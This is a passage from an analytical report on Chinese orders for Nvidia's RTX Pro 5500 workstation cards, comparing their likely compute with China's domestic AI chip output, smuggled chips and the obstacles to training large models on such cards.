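All the later figures are for the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia introduced in September 2026. The Financial Times put Chinese interest at more than 2 million cards. A week later, on 20 October, Reuters reported orders of more than 3 million from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and more than 6 million from all Chinese customers. In early November, Bloomberg also put the total at about 6 million, worth about $70 billion. In December, The Information put the total at more than 10 million.

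These totals overlap, so adding them together would double-count. The three companies' 3 million are part of Reuters' 6 million, which are presumably part of The Information's 10 million.

| Report | Chinese orders for the Pro 5500 | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, October | more than 2 million | first shipments at the end of 2026 at the earliest |
| Reuters, October | more than 3 million from three companies, more than 6 million in total | 5–10% of requests; at most 3 million made worldwide in 2027 |
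| Bloomberg, November | about 6 million | about 1% within four months; about 700,000 by the end of 2027 |
| The Information, December | more than 10 million | about 6 million made over one to two years |

The three companies ordered cards with a list value of over $35 billion. Tom's Hardware wrote that they had "spent" this amount, but Nvidia had not delivered the cards and had told customers it might not be able to.

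### Who has confirmed the orders?

The order totals all come from unnamed sources. Two people gave Reuters the figures for the three companies and for China as a whole, and each of its two supply figures came from one person, according to The Indian Express. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to Reuters.

Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the numbers. Its spokesperson told Reuters that Chinese producers of workstation chips and cards had seen "unprecedented growth since 2022", and complained that US export controls and Chinese import limits both restrict American firms. Nvidia was arguing that the controls help its Chinese competitors, but Tom's Hardware misread the remark about growth as a statement about Chinese demand for Nvidia's cards. The company declined to tell Bloomberg how many cards it would ship.

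One buyer, a financial technology and AI-computing company listed in Shenzhen called Tansun Technology, disclosed on 13 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 Pro 5500s from a supplier it did not name. At the reported price of $11,400 each, they would cost about $228 million. Tansun warned that shortages or foreign technology controls could delay or reduce the deliveries. The warning seems justified, since its order is about a third of the roughly 60,000 cards that all Chinese buyers expected within four months.

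Company accounts offer some indirect evidence. Leadtek, a Taiwanese company that distributes Nvidia's AI products and does more than 60% of its business in China, made a profit of NT$640 million in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with about NT$7 million a year earlier. These figures come from 聯合新聞網's *大陸CSP瘋搶輝達RTX PRO 5500 麗臺、微星、技嘉等受惠*, which gives early 2027 as the expected start of mass production for the Pro 5500. Leadtek's profits therefore suggest strong sales of earlier products and cannot confirm any orders for the new card.

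Public tenders can be more precise because they name the buyer and the product, but private companies such as ByteDance do not have to publish them. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American research group, uses Chinese government documents to identify universities and research institutions that sought restricted American AI hardware between July 2025 and January 2026. One contract, for a hospital AI platform at Peking University's Health Science Centre, included an Nvidia network switch.

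### How many cards will arrive?

The supply figures differ partly because they measure different things. Reuters' 3 million and The Information's 6 million refer to Nvidia's production, while Bloomberg's 1% and 700,000 refer to deliveries to China. Reuters' 5–10% is a share of requests, and another Ifeng (凤凰网) article, *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026), says this describes what Nvidia's partners might receive, not what each Chinese company will get.

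Two Nvidia employees told The Information that the company planned to make about 6 million cards over one to two years. Over two years, that would be 3 million a year, which matches the limit Reuters reported for 2027. If Nvidia made them all in one year, it would have doubled its earlier plan.

Reuters and Bloomberg also roughly agree on deliveries. If Chinese customers receive 5–10% of 6 million cards, they will get 300,000 to 600,000, slightly fewer than Bloomberg's 700,000 (about 12%). The 1% figure covers only the first four months. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报) reported in *英伟达中国客户据报订购600万颗晶片 未来四个月料仅获交付1%* that buyers expected several thousand cards by the end of 2026 and tens of thousands more around February 2027. One of Bloomberg's sources said only these two batches had confirmed delivery plans.

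The production and delivery figures are harder to reconcile. If Nvidia makes 3 million cards in 2027 and China receives 700,000, more than 2 million must go elsewhere. Customers in most other countries can buy the faster RTX Pro 6000, so they seem unlikely to want that many Pro 5500s. Nvidia will more likely make far fewer than 3 million, which Reuters' source gave as a maximum, not a target. Reuters also reported that from 2027 Nvidia would give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin, its next generation of data-centre hardware. Alternatively, the plan may have grown between November and December, in which case 700,000 is too low.

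The best available estimate is that China will have 700,000 Pro 5500s by the end of 2027, but it rests only on one large buyer's internal calculation, which one person passed on to Bloomberg. Exame rightly calls such figures buyers' expectations, not a schedule that Nvidia has guaranteed.

### Why the orders may be inflated

Shortages encourage companies to order more than they need. A company that needs 30,000 cards and expects to receive 10% of its order has good reason to ask for 300,000. It may also place the same order with several suppliers and keep whichever cards arrive first. When many buyers do this, total orders can rise sharply even if the number of cards they would install stays the same.

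The jump from 6 million to 10 million orders fits this pattern, since it followed reports that Nvidia could fill only a small part of the demand. Real demand probably grew too, because in November Washington restricted the foreign data centres that many Chinese companies had been renting. We can't tell from the order totals alone how much each contributed to the jump.

Market prices are better evidence of the shortage, because buyers have to pay them. The 5090's price roughly doubled in a year. One of Reuters' sources said the price of the 6000D in China had also doubled since Nvidia discontinued it. If the 6000D started at 50,000 yuan, it would now cost about $14,000, more than the Pro 5500's reported order price. Chinese companies clearly want many more cards than they can get, although perhaps not 10 million.

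The 6000D's history shows the risk of relying on early numbers. In the summer of 2025, JPMorgan expected Nvidia to produce about 1.5 million of them in the second half of the year, and Morgan Stanley predicted 2 million. According to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), several Chinese companies had planned to buy tens of thousands before Beijing told them to cancel their orders. The analyst note that TweakTown relayed in December 2025 put that year's production of the "B40", apparently another name for the same card, at 900,000. Beijing could also tell companies to cancel orders for the Pro 5500.

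### What the cards do

Reuters' three sources all said that Chinese companies want the Pro 5500 mainly for inference. The Financial Times reported that the cards companies had already bought suit simpler AI work such as prefill, which means processing the prompt.

For example, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 2 × 70 billion × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations to read a prompt of 10,000 tokens. This would take a Pro 5500 at least 2.3 seconds at 600 trillion operations per second, the highest 8-bit speed it could have while staying below 4,800 TPP. Reading the weights from memory once takes only 0.05 seconds, so slow memory hardly matters at this stage.

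In decode, when the model generates its reply, memory speed sets the limit instead. A Pro 5500 can generate no more than 20 tokens per second for a single user, so a 500-token reply takes at least 25 seconds. The H20 data-centre chip would take about 9 seconds, because its memory is nearly three times as fast. Reuters put the H20's price in 2025 at $10,000 to $12,000, about the same as the Pro 5500's.

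A company that owns both kinds of chip can therefore use workstation cards for prefill and chips with faster memory for decode. The workstation cards pass on their intermediate results only once per prompt, so the lack of a fast interconnect matters less than in training. The number of Chinese companies that divide the work this way is unknown.

The Financial Times also reported that the cards perform worse than leading Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, at most computing tasks. Companies buy them partly because domestic chips are scarce and partly because of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for running calculations on its GPUs. Most Chinese technology companies built their systems on CUDA before US controls pushed them towards alternatives such as Huawei's CANN, which programmers find harder to use. Moving existing CUDA programs to a workstation card takes much less work than moving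 them to a Huawei chip.

This advantage may shrink. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is working with Huawei to improve hardware and software, and Huawei is using AI tools to translate CUDA programs for its own platform. But companies still want Nvidia's cards. An executive at a large Chinese technology company told the Financial Times that regulators were asking whether firms really needed the Pro 5500, and that the answer was yes.

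Chinese firms may come to use the cards for more than inference. Liu reported in *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training* that companies including ByteDance had found they could train models on large groups of the cards, though so far only small models. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Chinese companies have asked server makers to improve the cards' performance.

Nvidia has planned for uses beyond a single desktop computer. Exame notes that the company designed the Pro 5500 for rack-mounted workstations whose computing power teams can share. Nvidia was also developing a server rack for 256 of the cards, but it has paused the project while it waits for guidance from Washington and Beijing.

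## How much compute could the cards add, compared with China's own chip output?

One large buyer expects Nvidia to deliver 700,000 Pro 5500s by the end of 2027. Their importance for China as a whole would depend on how much computing power the country gets from its own chips. IAPS's study of gaming cards concluded that even a determined buyer would get far less computing power from foreign cards than China would get from domestic AI chips. The study seems to date from about 2024, since it treats BIS's budget for fiscal year 2025 as undecided. Sales and production figures from 2026 now allow a rough check of its conclusion.

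### The stockpiling simulation

IAPS imagined a Chinese buyer, "the stockpiler", that acquires as many high-end gaming cards as it can until 2035. IAPS simulated how many cards this buyer could get under different limits on its budget, access to the gaming market and legal options. It also reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing to judge how well the cards would work together.

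In the baseline scenario, the buyer imports cards legally but with enough restraint to avoid provoking tighter controls. In the massive investment scenario, it spends much more and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS treated this scenario as an upper bound and considered it implausible, because BIS would probably react to imports on that scale. In the improved enforcement scenario, the buyer loses part of its legal access and has to get some cards from smugglers.

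The buyer could end up with hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years, though better policy and enforcement could cut the number by roughly a factor of three. Such a stockpile would add computing power equal to "about a fifth or less" of that from China's own AI chips. IAPS estimated that it could be used to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use, but it would not let China keep up with the most advanced developers.

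The forecast of card numbers has held up well. Chinese companies reportedly bought more than 1 million gaming and workstation cards in 2026 alone, although some were restricted 5090s. Orders for more than 6 million Pro 5500s look more like the scenario IAPS considered implausible. So far, though, Nvidia's production plans, rather than a reaction from BIS, have limited deliveries.

The "fifth or less" is the stockpile's computing power divided by the forecast computing power of AI chips made in China. The forecast excludes computing power that China imports, smuggles or rents abroad. If domestic chips came to 5 million H100-equivalents, the stockpile would come to at most 1 million, or a sixth of the two combined. Both figures are totals over several years, so dividing one year's purchases by one year's output can give a very different answer.

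IAPS considered its baseline likely if US controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed. Those controls would also reduce China's chip output, which would raise the ratio of the cards' compute to that output. The cards would therefore matter most when domestic chips are scarce, which is also when Chinese buyers would have the most reason to collect them.

Over a longer period, though, US law should make each compliant card less valuable relative to a Chinese chip. The study assumed cards fast enough to need a licence exception, but the cards that Chinese companies now order in the millions appear to stay below 4,800 TPP. Unless BIS raises that threshold, a compliant card sold in 2035 can be no faster by this measure than one sold in 2026. The threshold doesn't apply to Huawei's chips, whose speed is limited by what its factories can make.

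### The ratio with 2026 figures

A card just below 4,800 TPP is equivalent to at most about 0.30 of an H100 at either 16-bit or 8-bit speeds, so a million such cards would add at most about 303,000 H100-equivalents.

The best recent figures for Chinese chips come from the market research firm IDC. *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on IDC's data, puts shipments of AI accelerators to China at 2.008 million in the first half of 2026. Huawei supplied 572,000 of them. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, the chip designer Cambricon 5%, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon, another chip designer, 3%. These figures are by company, so they include any chips made in foreign factories.

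IDC counts chips without measuring their speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology, lists both the number of chips each company had sold and their total in H100-equivalents. Dividing one by the other gives a rating per chip:

| Company | Chips shipped, first half of 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
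| Huawei | 572,000 | 0.34–0.77 | 192,000–439,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | about 141,000 | 0.15 | 21,000 |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 0.26 | 26,000 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | about 80,000 | 0.13 | 10,000 |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 0.17 | 10,000 |
| Together | about 954,000 | | 260,000–507,000 |

Huawei's chips range in performance from the older Ascend 910B to the 910C, which joins two dies. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, probably falls between them. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. If he means the B300, Huawei's best chips have 0.47 to 0.76 times the computing power of an H100.

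At its legal maximum, a Pro 5500 is nearly as fast as a 910B and faster than the average chip from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon or Hygon. IAPS had expected Chinese AI chips to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. The forecast was good for most of them, but the 910C is more than twice as fast as any compliant card.

Doubling the half-year total gives 520,000 to 1.01 million H100-equivalents for 2026. The true figure may be higher, because Huawei planned to ship most of its 950PRs in the second half and the total leaves out the smaller suppliers that IDC doesn't name. The next table assumes that output in 2027 equals output in 2026, and that every foreign card runs at the legal maximum. For earlier years, it uses ChinaTalk's total of 904,000 H100-equivalents for all Chinese-designed chips, including those made abroad.

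| Foreign cards | H100-equivalents, at most | Chinese chips used for comparison | H100-equivalents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million bought in 2026 | 303,000 | Output of 2026 | 0.52–1.01 million | 30–58% |
| 700,000 Pro 5500s expected by the end of 2027 | 212,000 | Output of 2026 and 2027 | 1.04–2.03 million | 10–20% |
| Both groups | 515,000 | All output to the end of 2027 | 1.94–2.93 million | 18–27% |
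| Both groups | 515,000 | The same, without Huawei's chips from before 2026 | 1.24–2.23 million | 23–41% |
| 6 million Pro 5500s, if Nvidia filled every order | 1.82 million | All output to the end of 2027 | 1.94–2.93 million | 62–94% |

The third row is closest to what IAPS measured, and its range includes one-fifth, but this doesn't clearly confirm the figure. The first group includes restricted 5090s, which count as about 0.42 of an H100 each, and the other cards may run well below their legal maximum. Nvidia could also have halved the Pro 5500's speed in the arithmetic mode normally used for training, in which case 700,000 of them would count as about 106,000 H100s.

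The fourth row shows how much the comparison depends on what counts as "made in China". *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of US export controls. The Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's total needed only about 1.9 million dies, if each 910B uses one and each 910C uses two, so TSMC's dies could account for all of them. Most of these chips therefore don't belong in an estimate of what Chinese factories can make.

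Feith cites a lower estimate of Huawei's output from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects the company to produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. That is about 235,000 to 607,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 385,000 to 878,000 from doubling IDC's figure. With the lower estimate, 1 million cards would equal 41–82% of the five companies' output for the year. But the same think tank puts American production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, and 1 million compliant cards would equal only about 1.2% of that.

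IDC also counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That figure is hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's claim, which The Indian Express repeats, that US restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of China's data-centre chip market to effectively nothing. IDC may have counted workstation cards such as the RTX Pro 6000D because Chinese firms install them in servers. In that case, IDC's total already includes many of the million cards bought in 2026, and adding the two figures would count those cards twice.

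### The cards beside China's existing computing power

China also has legally imported and smuggled data-centre chips, and rents capacity abroad. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. It puts this at roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million.

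ChinaTalk puts the computing power available to Chinese companies at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but they rent about 1 million of these remotely from foreign data centres. The 1.8 million inside China come from Chinese-designed chips (904,000), legal imports (about 460,000) and smuggled chips (about 452,000). A million compliant cards would increase the computing power inside China by at most 17%. They would replace only about 30% of the rented capacity, which the American rule of November 2026 now threatens.

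The two totals for chips inside China are close, partly because ChinaTalk took much of its data from Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* makes a separate estimate based on demand. It adds up what Chinese AI services and training runs need, which is at least about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes that China uses only 20% of its fleet. The result is again 2.8 million, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because assuming 40% would give 1.4 million.

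Chinese statistics provide another check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official figure of 788 EFLOPS (788 million trillion 16-bit operations per second) for June 2025. It also cites an IDC forecast of 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of that year, equal to about 1.05 million H100s. If official statistics miss smuggled chips, the comparable ChinaTalk figure is reasonably close, at about 1.36 million H100s.

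Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. On the supply side, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up by assuming that the authorities and journalists had found about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. On the demand side, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each might handle in a year, which gave a median of about 700,000.

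Epoch AI's 90% range for the combined estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes undetected. In the supply-side figure, two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total: servers from Super Micro and chips apparently missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

Trade statistics give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap could represent servers holding about 180,000 H100-equivalents, if they cost as much per unit of computing power as those in the Super Micro case. Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, because countries can classify the same shipment differently.

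Smuggled data-centre chips have probably given China more computing power than a million lawful workstation cards could. One B200, which ChinaTalk rates at about 2.5 H100s, has as much arithmetic speed as eight of those cards. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled computing power at 660,000 H100-equivalents, and it would take almost 1.6 million restricted RTX 5090s to match that. The estimate probably misses most smuggled gaming cards, because the chips Epoch AI identifies by model are all data-centre types.

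### Could Chinese factories switch to AI chips?

China could also make more AI chips by switching factory capacity from other products. The most obvious of these is phone processors, which SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes on the same advanced production lines as Huawei's Ascend chips.

Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC wants to increase capacity fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of about 20,000, so the two accounts of SMIC's existing capacity differ by more than a factor of two.

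In 2025 SMIC used a relatively small share of this capacity for Ascend dies. A single defect can ruin a die, and large dies are more likely to contain one, so SMIC loses more of each wafer when it makes Ascends than when it makes small phone processors, which are better business. Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC could quickly switch more capacity to Ascends. They estimated that a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies, and that all of it could produce tens of millions a year.

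Huawei could make fewer phones and use the wafers for its Ascend AI chips instead. China would still have phones from Oppo and Xiaomi, which have their processors made at TSMC. Huawei is also building chip factories, although it is unclear who owns some of them.

Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips such as the 910C need, before it ran out of capacity at SMIC. China had acquired about 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at roughly eight stacks per chip. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the month between the US announcing controls on HBM in December 2024 and enforcing them.

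They expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025, and CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited HBM. At 0.77 of an H100 each, 5 million 910Cs would provide over 3.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twelve times as much compute as a million compliant graphics cards. By this estimate, a supply of HBM would add far more compute than any plausible supply of Nvidia workstation cards, and switching chip production capacity from phones to AI would add little without more HBM.

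### What happened to the memory forecast?

The forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips for 2026 was too low, since IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half alone. IDC's total may include older 910Bs, which have one die instead of two and probably need less memory. That could explain part of the difference, but Huawei's shipments still seem too high even for a full-year total equivalent to 300,000 910Cs.

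Huawei's own plans were a better guide to China's chip output. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei intended to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. Bloomberg's sources called a tripling of China's total chip output unrealistic. Tom's Hardware later reported a 2026 target of about 750,000 of the newer 950PRs.

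Huawei now designs its own HBM. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), Huawei's 950PR chip has 128 GB of it, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, and the more expensive 950DT has 144 GB at 4 terabytes per second. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume, and that Huawei does not name its supplier. CXMT is reportedly making early runs of HBM3E, a recent type, but its share prospectus lists no HBM project.

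HBM may still limit production even though the numerical forecast was wrong. Huawei could have used leftover foreign stacks, smuggled ones, or ones from an undisclosed Chinese supplier. The first two sources could run out, while the third could grow, and shipment totals don't show which Huawei relied on.

Estimates of past production differ almost as much as the forecasts. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* repeated a report that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs in 2024. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips that year, mostly 910Bs, and considered the lower number badly wrong. An error of this size would change the ratio of foreign cards to Chinese chips more than assuming 700,000 cards instead of 1 million would.

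Patel and colleagues also dismissed GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, as a way round the HBM shortage because they thought it too slow for leading language models and large-scale inference. Chinese companies have since ordered millions of GDDR cards, mainly for inference. Slow memory has not deterred them, at least while they have few better options. The 950PR, for example, has only about 14% more memory bandwidth than a Pro 5500.

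### Chinese-made graphics cards

Chinese companies also design graphics cards, which could in principle do AI work. According to Architects' Tech Alliance's *2026 China GPU Chip Industry*, Moore Threads, the best-known of these companies, sells both gaming GPUs and data-centre cards and can supply clusters of 10,000 cards. Chinese firms don't have to keep these cards below 4,800 TPP for the home market, because the US thresholds apply to exports to China.

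The quantities are small, however. ChinaTalk estimated that Moore Threads had shipped about 25,000 AI chips by mid-2025, equivalent in compute to about 3,750 H100s. That is 0.4% of the compute from all Chinese-designed chips. Each chip is about half as fast as a Pro 5500 at its legal maximum, so even ten times as many would provide less compute than 125,000 Pro 5500s at that maximum.

Moore Threads and several similar firms are growing. World Journal's *華為、百度領軍 中國AI晶片出貨今明年大爆發* reported in January 2026 that at least nine Chinese AI chip companies had each shipped, or taken orders for, more than 10,000 chips. The prospectuses of Moore Threads, MetaX, Iluvatar and Enflame all showed cumulative shipments of more than 10,000.

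Converting Chinese gaming cards into AI cards would add little compute unless more chips were available to make them. Card makers that use SMIC's advanced lines compete with Ascend for wafers. Using GDDR memory avoids the HBM shortage, but CXMT does not list GDDR among its products, so makers of these cards would probably need another supplier. Chinese graphics cards could still be useful for serving small models, and their owners could convert them to AI work without needing permission. But there is no sign in the available shipment figures that Chinese gaming computers hold a large amount of uncounted computing power.

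### Do Chinese chips reduce demand for Nvidia's cards?

IAPS argued that Chinese firms' interest in foreign gaming cards would depend largely on domestic alternatives. If China made far more of its own chips and built good software for them, firms would have little reason to use foreign cards except in the short term.

Figures for 2026 seem at first to contradict this. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC follows increased their shipments from the year before, and Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion. Yet Chinese orders for the Pro 5500 reached the millions. Alibaba, which designs its own AI chips, still joined ByteDance and Tencent in ordering more than 3 million Nvidia cards.

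The contradiction mostly disappears if unmet demand is what matters. Domestic output has grown, but the companies' needs have grown faster. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company had no plan to export AI chips on a large scale because demand at home already exceeded its supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Tom's Hardware reported that the price of the 950PR had risen by about 20%. Companies that cannot get enough Ascends have good reason to order Nvidia cards as well.

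Nvidia's Pro 5500 is not clearly cheaper than Chinese inference chips. Its reported order price is about 77,000 yuan, while World Journal put the Chinese chips at between 30,000 and 200,000 yuan in early 2026. An engineer at a local state-owned computing company told the magazine Caijing that Baidu's and Alibaba's chips produced tokens faster than Nvidia's H20 when running models adapted for them. This is one unnamed person's test, but it suggests that firms are ordering the Pro 5500 more because of shortages than because domestic chips are poor.

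A weakly sourced ranking is consistent with this. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* lists ByteDance as the second-largest buyer of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and DeepSeek as the fourth. The three largest buyers' contracts total 112.8 billion yuan (about $17 billion), which is more than the total AI chip revenue Huawei expected for 2026, so the figures are either wrong or cover more than one year. If the ranking is right, ByteDance is among the biggest customers for both Huawei's chips and Nvidia's cards.

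The software for Huawei's chips has improved too, mainly for inference. In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, which it had already adapted to Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud offered the model within hours. The adaptation weakens the advantage that CUDA gives Nvidia's workstation cards, because a company can now run a leading Chinese model on Ascend chips without rewriting it.

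The evidence on training is less clear. In 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model, and that most of the company's output still came from Western hardware. Adapting V4 to run on Ascends does not show that DeepSeek trained it on them. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that question and a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

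Reports about Alibaba offer even less evidence. MEXC News wrote that Alibaba and Baidu had "dumped Nvidia for domestically developed chips", but Alibaba's later order for the Pro 5500 contradicts this. World Journal says more cautiously that customers had used Huawei's and Baidu's chips for some model training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and "beginning to power training runs".

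If these reports are right, they suggest that a company could reserve its scarce Ascends for training and use Nvidia's workstation cards to answer users' questions (inference). Training on Chinese chips would then temporarily increase demand for foreign cards, because every Ascend in a training cluster is unavailable for inference. IAPS allows for such a short-term effect, but does not say in its summary how long it might last.

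The first months of 2027 will provide a better test of IAPS's view on domestic alternatives. Huawei expected to begin large shipments of its 950DT training systems around the turn of the year, and its roadmap schedules the faster Ascend 960 for the first quarter. Commercial deliveries of the Pro 5500 are due in the same quarter. If companies cancel Nvidia orders as the Huawei systems arrive, IAPS will have been right, unless Beijing told them to cancel.

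## What stands in the way of training a frontier model on these cards?

On paper, the workstation cards that Chinese companies expect to receive could do almost as much arithmetic as the largest known training run used. A Pro 5500 that stays below 4,800 TPP can perform at most 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If each card reaches that limit and a training run achieves 25% utilisation, each would perform 75 trillion operations per second. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 100,000 cards would perform 100,000 × 75 × 10¹² × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

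The 700,000 cards that one large buyer expects by the end of 2027 would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any other training run it knows of.

Both assumptions could be wrong. Nvidia has not published the card's speed, and if it has halved the speed of the arithmetic mode normally used for training, the totals halve too. A utilisation of 25% is low for a small run. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) reached about 73% with 24 RTX 5090 gaming cards at Tsinghua University, measured against a peak speed that allows for their mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. But their model had only about 2 billion weights, and in a much larger run, cards spend more of their time waiting for data from one another.

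A company with fewer cards could train for longer, but only up to a point. At the same speed, 100,000 cards would need about 770 days to match Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that training runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and software may become obsolete and developers don't want to release an outdated model.

### Does the model fit?

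A common training setup uses 16 bytes of memory for each weight. The weight takes two bytes, and so does its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next correction. The other twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes, the full memory of about 190 Pro 5500s, not counting intermediate results.

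Korea JoongAng Daily lists memory capacity among the Pro 5500's weaknesses for training, but the card has slightly more memory than an 80 GB H100. A model that fills the memory of 200 H100s would need 500 RTX 5090s to hold it.

Older tests of gaming cards therefore make the Pro 5500 look worse than it is. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) compared Nvidia's A800 data-centre chip with the RTX 4090 and 3090, which have 24 GB of memory each. In most pretraining tests, the A800 processed more than 50 times as many tokens per second as the gaming cards. Storing numbers with fewer bits reduced the gap to about a factor of two.

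Lack of memory probably explains most of the difference. One of the models tested had 7 billion weights, which take 112 GB at 16 bytes each. The 3090s supported NVLink, a faster link, but adding it improved performance by only about 10%.

Developers can also move part of the training data to the host computer's ordinary memory. *MegaTrain* (2026) used this method to train a model with 14 billion weights on a single 24 GB RTX 3090, at about 30 trillion operations per second. At that speed, training the model on a trillion tokens would take about 88 years. The method lets a larger model fit on one card, but a large training run still needs thousands of cards.

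The Pro 5500's slow memory should matter less in training than in decode. Training involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and the chip uses each number many times after reading it once, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that an H100 needs square grids about 900 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. By the same formula, a Pro 5500 at its legal maximum needs grids only about 640 wide, because it falls further behind the H100 in arithmetic speed than in memory speed.

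### Four ways to split a model

A large run has to divide the work among many chips, and developers have four methods for doing so. Each method sends different data between the chips:

| Method | What each chip handles | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and its own share of the text | Gradients for all the weights | Once per update of the weights |
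| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results for every token | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | One list of numbers per token, passed to the next chip | At each boundary between blocks |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts" | One list of numbers per token, sent to an expert | In every layer that has experts |

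Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many separate parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

Data and tensor parallelism both require an all-reduce, in which each chip holds part of a sum and all of them need the total before they can continue. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that with N chips, each must receive at least 2(N − 1)/N numbers for every number in the result. This is 1.75 for eight chips and approaches two as N grows.

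Developers usually combine several methods, because each one generates more traffic as it splits the work further. *NIXT* (2026) describes a test run of a model with 340 billion weights on 2,048 H100s. The eight chips in each server split every layer between them (tensor parallelism), and each group of eight servers formed a pipeline. This made 32 copies of the model, which worked on different text (data parallelism). The developers of Falcon-180B similarly used 8-way tensor, 8-way pipeline and 64-way data parallelism on 4,096 GPUs.

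In both cases, eight chips shared each layer. A typical Nvidia server also has eight chips. According to Epoch AI, developers use tensor parallelism only over fast links such as NVLink, because the chips exchange data so often. The Pro 5500 has no NVLink, so its users must either send this data over PCIe or give up tensor parallelism.

### What the slow links cost

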